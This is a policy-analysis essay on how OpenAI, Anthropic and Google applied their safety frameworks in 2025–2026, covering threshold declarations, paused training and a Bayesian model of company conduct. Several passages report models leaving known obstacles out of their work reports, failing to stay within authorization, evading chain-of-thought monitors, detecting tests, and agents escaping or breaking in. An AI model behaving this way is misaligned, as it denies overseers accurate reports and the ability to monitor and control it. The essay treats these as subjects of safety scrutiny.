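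Also in late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched that month. It said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI had only delayed GPT-6 Astra, but it cancelled this release entirely. This is the clearest case in either company's record of a finished model being withheld because of its behaviour, although OpenAI's framework has no threshold for this and did not clearly require the decision.

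The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of its safety results. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault, though GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1.

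GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, and saw no plan to fix this. He conceded that, for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

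### The claim of an automated research intern

On 6 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It defined this as a system that, "under human direction", can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced person several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

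The most quoted figure is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, having passed one-to-one only in June. This measures how long the agents ran, although Fortune (2026) reported it as more than three days of research output for each human day. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends the night on a successful one. An agent-workday is eight hours, so 3.1 of them come to about 25 hours, roughly what one agent per researcher would reach by running day and night.

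Other figures have similar limits. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown a lot. Perhaps the most telling evidence is that researchers were asking their colleagues for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding its technical help sessions.

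Success on real tasks is a better measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed what researchers asked of them, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' work.

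Agents that need this much help are a long way from finishing a multi-day project alone. If a three-day project consists of four six-hour tasks, and an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each one unaided, it has about a 6% chance of finishing all four. That 50% is higher than OpenAI's figures suggest. Real tasks aren't independent, and a good agent can return to its mistakes, so the true chance may be higher than 6%, but the calculation shows why the word "intern" and the phrase "under human direction" matter.

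The claim is therefore plausible in the modest sense in which OpenAI defined it. OpenAI gave no single estimate of how much this speeds up AI progress. It wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that the overall pace would probably not keep up with these metrics because other bottlenecks remain. Anthropic, by contrast, has given an upper bound for its own speed-up, which METR could check against private data. Outsiders can't tell from the September figures how close OpenAI is to the fivefold acceleration that would mark the Critical level.

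### From below High to High

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it did not rate the model High for self-improvement, the level at which a model is like a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. It used five sets of tests:

- finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
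- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip
- improving existing open models within five hours
- solving 72 problems of the kind found in data science competitions

Astra scored 78.05% on the bugs, which matches 32 out of 41. OpenAI described this as below its "indicative threshold" for High and thought that debugging might be an early sign of wider gains in research ability. The other tests are further from the definition. OpenAI noted that speeding up a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a frontier run.

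OpenAI's own figures from three days later make this a closer call than the card suggests. The threshold concerns the effect on researchers, and by mid-August those researchers were working with agents all day. Arguably, they already had the assistant the threshold describes. In OpenAI's defence, the agents needed help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, and a mid-career engineer usually would not. The September decision was defensible, but a debugging score could not settle it. The records of how researchers use agents, which OpenAI published separately, bear more directly on the definition.

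Ten weeks later, OpenAI did rate GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, but not GPT-6.2 Sol. It kept both models at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High self-improvement from others included for information. A version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation, which paying ChatGPT users began to receive a week later, also meets the High level, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

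OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying "externally" that met the threshold. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier, which matters because a model can speed up research as soon as staff start using it. If so, OpenAI had to apply High-level security during that model's development, but the framework did not require an announcement before release.

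Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting that it had crossed the line "rather than dodging". He described the added monitoring and alignment checks as "not nothing", but did not expect them to be enough if it mattered most.

Admitting that the model had reached High also required little of OpenAI. At High, OpenAI must meet its High standard of security, and it had spent the autumn building stricter controls for a model that was Critical in cybersecurity. Its promise to halt development applies only at Critical. OpenAI announced the High rating and released the model on the same day, and it did not report stopping training, internal use or release because of the rating. It did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025, when the safeguards for ChatGPT agent were already in place.

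### Limits for every company

On the day of the research-intern announcement, Pachocki published a separate warning about the dangers of faster AI progress. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, Fortune reports. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement by aligned AI.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal at the end of November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay on pacing. They suggested that shared safety standards should limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people's own abilities developed. Each time a company's models were about to pass a limit, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

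They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding, and that society should decide how far AI may go. They also want the standards to apply consistently to different technical approaches. To show why companies need common rules, OpenAI cited its autumn pause, when it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

A similar worry about competitors led Anthropic in February to stop promising to pause even if its competitors did not. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework, but the published version still included its promise to halt at Critical when OpenAI designated Astra under it.

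Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. They were clearer that the test for the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. A strict version of the proposed limit might therefore have stopped a model that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier.

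## Do the 2025 cases predict conduct at research-automation thresholds?

The three biological decisions of 2025 had enough in common to turn into a forecast. If Anthropic and OpenAI act at other thresholds as they did with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, six things should happen:

- The company describes its decision as a precaution, taken because it cannot rule the danger out.
- It announces the decision together with a product launch.
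- It releases the model with added safeguards.
- It loosens a rule shortly before the rule would bind it.
- It does not stop training.
- It judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

The prediction about loosened rules is based only on Anthropic's case. Anthropic changed its security footnote eight days before launching Opus 4. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it had last rewritten its rules three months earlier.

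Three decisions since then test the prediction. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its research-automation threshold. OpenAI found in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. The cyber case isn't about research automation, but it is the only time OpenAI has faced a rule that could stop development.

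| Prediction | Anthropic, research automation | OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI, High in self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a precaution | Broken: declared the threshold met, based on forecasts | Fulfilled: could not rule the level out | Broken: said the model met the level |
| Comes with a launch | Broken: appeared in a share prospectus | Broken: came 27 days before release | Fulfilled: same day |
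| Release goes ahead with safeguards | Unknown: no released model judged over the threshold | Fulfilled, after a delay | Fulfilled |
| Rule loosened shortly before it binds | Fulfilled: threshold made harder to reach in July | Broken: promise to halt still in the text | Unknown: rewrite announced in August |
| Training does not stop | Broken: pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Broken: Astra work paused where controls fell short | Fulfilled: no pause reported because of the rating |
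| Company judges its own safeguards | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

Nine of the eighteen marks are fulfilled, seven are broken and two are unknown. The total means little, because a prediction about the wording of an announcement counts as much as one about stopping a training run. It's also easy, after the fact, to choose six features that make a pattern look stronger or weaker than it is.

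OpenAI's High rating in November closely followed its handling of GPT-5, including its use of safeguards it had already built for an earlier model. The pattern fits much less well where OpenAI had to do something new.

### Three marks that need explaining

The November declaration went further than the Opus 4 decision, because Anthropic made a definite finding, but that finding had few automatic consequences.

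Anthropic's situation in August 2026 is a closer parallel to the Opus 4 decision. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the unpublished version of its August Risk Report, put its central estimate of the speed-up just below the factor of 2 that defines the threshold. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed 2. METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the indicators in that version.

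That figure is 98.5% of the threshold. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was 90% of the maximum Anthropic considered acceptable, and about half the level it associated with significant added risk. Anthropic activated its protections in response to the biological result, but judged the research result to be below the threshold.

There were good reasons to treat them differently. The two figures measure very different things, and METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But version 3.4 of the RSP had also changed the rule, so that doubt no longer counts as crossing the threshold. Some of the caution of 2025 may therefore have come from the old rule, in which case it would not continue under the new one.

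Others had publicly reached the same view before Anthropic made its declaration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote on 6 November that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted report. Anthropic had warned investors four days before her post that it might imminently meet the threshold, so it was not simply responding to critics.

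The delay to pretraining is a departure from 2025, when neither company reported stopping any training. Amodei announced it on 30 November, after the declaration of 10 November, but the declaration may not have caused it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus of 26 October. The company said it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. If the two delays are the same, as the blogger assumes, Anthropic made the decision before the declaration.

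The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, of three unreleased models METR studied, one finished training in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, so Anthropic may have finished training two more models between crossing it and saying so.

The remaining mark, self-judgement, is the only one whose prediction came true in every column. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on risk and on any resulting plans, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy. At OpenAI, leadership still decides, on the advice of an internal group.

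Outsiders saw much more of Anthropic's reasoning than they had in 2025. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the section's internal text for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. Anthropic was stricter with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the supporting evidence.

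An outside evaluator can now publicly disagree with Anthropic on the basis of private evidence, but it still cannot decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. This may catch errors, but Claude is hardly an independent judge of whether models like Claude are dangerous.

### The inference in numbers

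Anthropic and OpenAI declared their safeguards ready at each 2025 launch, so a developer willing to wait for safeguards and one unwilling to wait would both have released. A small calculation shows how much the launches could reveal. All the numbers in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Assume that there are three kinds of developer:

- A careless developer ignores its thresholds when it can.
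- A fair-weather developer applies the promised safeguards but will not wait for them.
- A patient developer applies them and waits if they are late.

Suppose that before 2025 an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be a careless, fair-weather or patient developer. The company then applies protections that it could have argued its way out of, and launches. Suppose also that a careless developer had a 10% chance of doing this, and the other two kinds had a 90% chance each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the company is careless falls from 33% to about 5%, which is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9). The probabilities that it is fair-weather or patient rise to about 47% each.

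The 2025 decisions are therefore good evidence that neither company was careless, but they provide no evidence about whether either was patient. More launches of the same kind would not help, because a patient company and an impatient one would be equally likely to make the same decisions.

For the later evidence, it is simpler to set the careless developer aside and start the other two at 50% each:

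| What the observer sees | Chance if fair-weather | Chance if patient | New chance that the developer is patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch with safeguards declared ready | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A rule loosened shortly before it binds | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| A costly delay with no other obvious cause | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| A costly delay that an incident, public pressure or a share sale might explain | 25% | 50% | 67% |

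A single loosened rule or costly delay changes the odds that a company is patient more than any number of smooth launches. Anthropic has both loosened a rule and made a costly delay. If the delay had no other obvious cause, the two observations together imply a 63% chance that Anthropic is patient. If a share sale or public pressure might explain the delay, the chance is 40%. The record therefore raises or lowers the estimate from its starting point depending on whether a fair-weather company would also have delayed training that autumn.

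OpenAI did not loosen its rule before the Astra decision, and its pauses followed the Hugging Face breach, so this calculation would put it at 67%. That does not make OpenAI the more trustworthy company, because the calculation gives both companies the same starting chance and OpenAI has not yet published the framework rewrite it announced in August.

The estimate that a patient developer would loosen a rule 20% of the time is the easiest to dispute, because a patient developer also fixes bad rules, and some of Anthropic's old rules were hard to apply. If the figure were 50%, the loosening would lower the chance that the developer is patient only from 50% to 45%.

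### Google did the same in 2025

Both companies were founded with safety as part of their purpose. If that explained the 2025 pattern, we would expect a developer with a different history to have acted differently. Google, a large advertising and cloud business that has been publicly traded since 2004, is one such developer.

In August 2025, between the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached an early-warning level, which is meant to come before Google's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google released the model to paying subscribers with added safeguards.

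Google's conduct closely matches the 2025 pattern. It acted before it had established that the model was dangerous, announced the warning alongside a launch, and judged its own safeguards. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to companies founded on safety. All three developers were worried about similar misuse and could reduce the risk by blocking a narrow range of answers.

Anthropic might reply that the others followed its example. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", which Mowshowitz describes as showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them. Anthropic went first and the others followed within three months, which fits this explanation. The timing fits equally well with three companies with similar models reaching the same problem at about the same time.

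There are fewer cases to compare in 2026. According to The Indian Express, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Companies give up little by supporting a slowdown until one happens, and Google went on to release four Gemini 4 models in October and November.

The reported training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic look more like a difference in character. But OpenAI's largest pauses followed break-ins and escapes by its own agents, and a company with no special concern for safety might also have stopped to repair its systems. Amodei says there was no incident behind Anthropic's pretraining delay, so that delay is the better candidate for such a difference.

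### If the policies worked as written

One reading is that the companies did not have to stop in 2025 because they had prepared early, as the policies intended, and that outsiders have mistaken this success for a lack of evidence. OpenAI had not prepared for a model like Astra, and in August 2026 it stopped the work that lacked the new controls. Anthropic counted the progress it expected as well as the progress it had measured, so it declared its threshold met while researchers were still arguing about the measurement.

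One of those arguments is about the size of the speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord says that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord estimates from the test scores that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. If Ord is right, Anthropic made its declaration well before it had to.

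There was also no obvious emergency. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration but could not yet do highly significant, fully autonomous work on the most important stages of training. A company could reasonably keep using such a model under supervision while it strengthened its security.

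The weak point is the phrase "as written". The policy Anthropic followed in November 2026 was nine months old, and in writing it Anthropic had removed the stricter promises that applied to Opus 4. That policy may have worked, but it was not the one outsiders had seen work in 2025.

Someone who holds this view should expect Anthropic to explain in its next Risk Report which safeguards have improved and how it will meet its plans for this threshold, and should expect an outside reviewer to see the forecasts behind the declaration. They should also expect OpenAI to halt development if a model reaches Critical in self-improvement, and not to use the freed computing power to speed up other research.

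### If companies accept safeguards only while they are cheap

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* contains an early version of this prediction. In February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told its author, Garrison Lovely, that voluntary governance works for a while, but competitive pressure takes over as AI gets close to human level. In May 2025, Lovely asked whether the Opus 4 precedent would hold as competition grew.

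Restrictions on research automation would burden the companies more than the biological safeguards did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone.

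Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, or about $1.4 billion a week. These commitments give the company a strong reason to keep its computers busy, but delaying one pretraining run does not leave them idle.

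The more a new model improves on the last one, the more output a team loses by waiting 14 days to use it for capability research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. If those estimates were accurate, a team that went back to Mythos 5 for 14 days would lose half its output, or seven days' work. The real loss is probably far smaller, because employees' estimates of this kind are unreliable and twice the output does not mean twice the progress.

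Against this reading, both companies have held back models even when doing so hurt them commercially. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

But those are limits on release, which cost the developer revenue but still let it use the model in its own research. A narrower reading fits the record better, that companies will sacrifice a lot to limit what customers can do and much less to limit what they do themselves. The main exceptions are OpenAI's pauses of tool use and training in August and September, which came after its agents had caused or risked harm outside the company.

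On this view, Anthropic will begin pretraining in January unless something goes wrong. The 14-day wait will stay short, or disappear once a rival moves ahead. OpenAI will keep announcing thresholds on launch days, after it has already built the safeguards.

### If rules bend when they are about to bind

Anthropic has changed a rule at an awkward moment at least four times. It loosened the security footnote just before Opus 4, dropped the lower research-automation threshold in February 2026, narrowed the novel-weapons threshold two days before Opus 4.8, and raised the research-automation threshold a week before the date its August Risk Report covered.

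Anthropic gave a reason for each policy change, usually a sensible one. The case against the company rests on how often the changes came just before a model launch. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic lists five new versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks, and it was also releasing models every few weeks. Some changes would have fallen just before a launch by chance.

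The direction of the changes is a better test, and it is mixed. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July, it began requiring itself to disclose redactions, but it also narrowed its promise to share the full Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Larger companies need tighter control of secrets, but this change means fewer people can notice when the public version leaves something out.

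In November, Anthropic declared that it had crossed a threshold it had made harder to reach four months earlier, which does not fit this reading well. The best reply is that Anthropic had already, in February, removed the burdensome consequences of crossing the threshold, so by November it had no need to avoid it.

OpenAI fits less well because its framework still contains its promise to halt. But OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only after it judged the safeguards sufficient, and a company can avoid a rule by timing its decisions, without changing the rule's text.

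Both companies are now considering new rules. Anthropic told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It may revise the RSP to keep people in control of that work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If the companies weaken rules that start to constrain them, Anthropic's revision will be vague about what it must stop doing or will narrow the class of models that trigger its promises to delay, and OpenAI's new framework will soften its promise to halt. A firm limit on automated research, adopted while Anthropic's models are close to it, would be strong evidence against that pattern.

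### If outside pressure or the share sale explains the delays

Tech Trenches makes the most cynical case. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later. It released Mythos 5.2 ten days before listing its shares and announced the training delay 11 days after the listing. The blogger thinks Anthropic released the products that bring in revenue on time and delayed a training run that nobody outside the company can see.

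The blogger notes that shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, but that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The blogger also concedes that nobody can prove the company timed its warnings. As with the rule changes, a company that launches products this often will make most of its announcements near a launch.

There are better reasons to doubt that the share sale caused the delay. Anthropic first disclosed the delay among the risks in its prospectus, where it also warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. These disclosures seem unlikely to attract buyers. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic had also begun withholding Mythos in February, months before it confidentially filed for the listing in June.

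Shareholders could not easily force a change afterwards either. Observer reports that Amodei and his six co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. They can therefore keep a costly delay in place against investors' wishes or end one early.

Public pressure better explains OpenAI's conduct. Its July and September pauses followed incidents that became public, and it defended the September pause partly by asking for rules that would also bind its competitors. But not all the pressure favoured caution, since President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a slowdown. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, although only days after an agent had escaped.

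If pressure is the main cause, the next pause will follow an accident or a serious attempt at legislation, and delays will become rarer as attention moves elsewhere. Anthropic would then have little reason to postpone its January run again unless something new went wrong.
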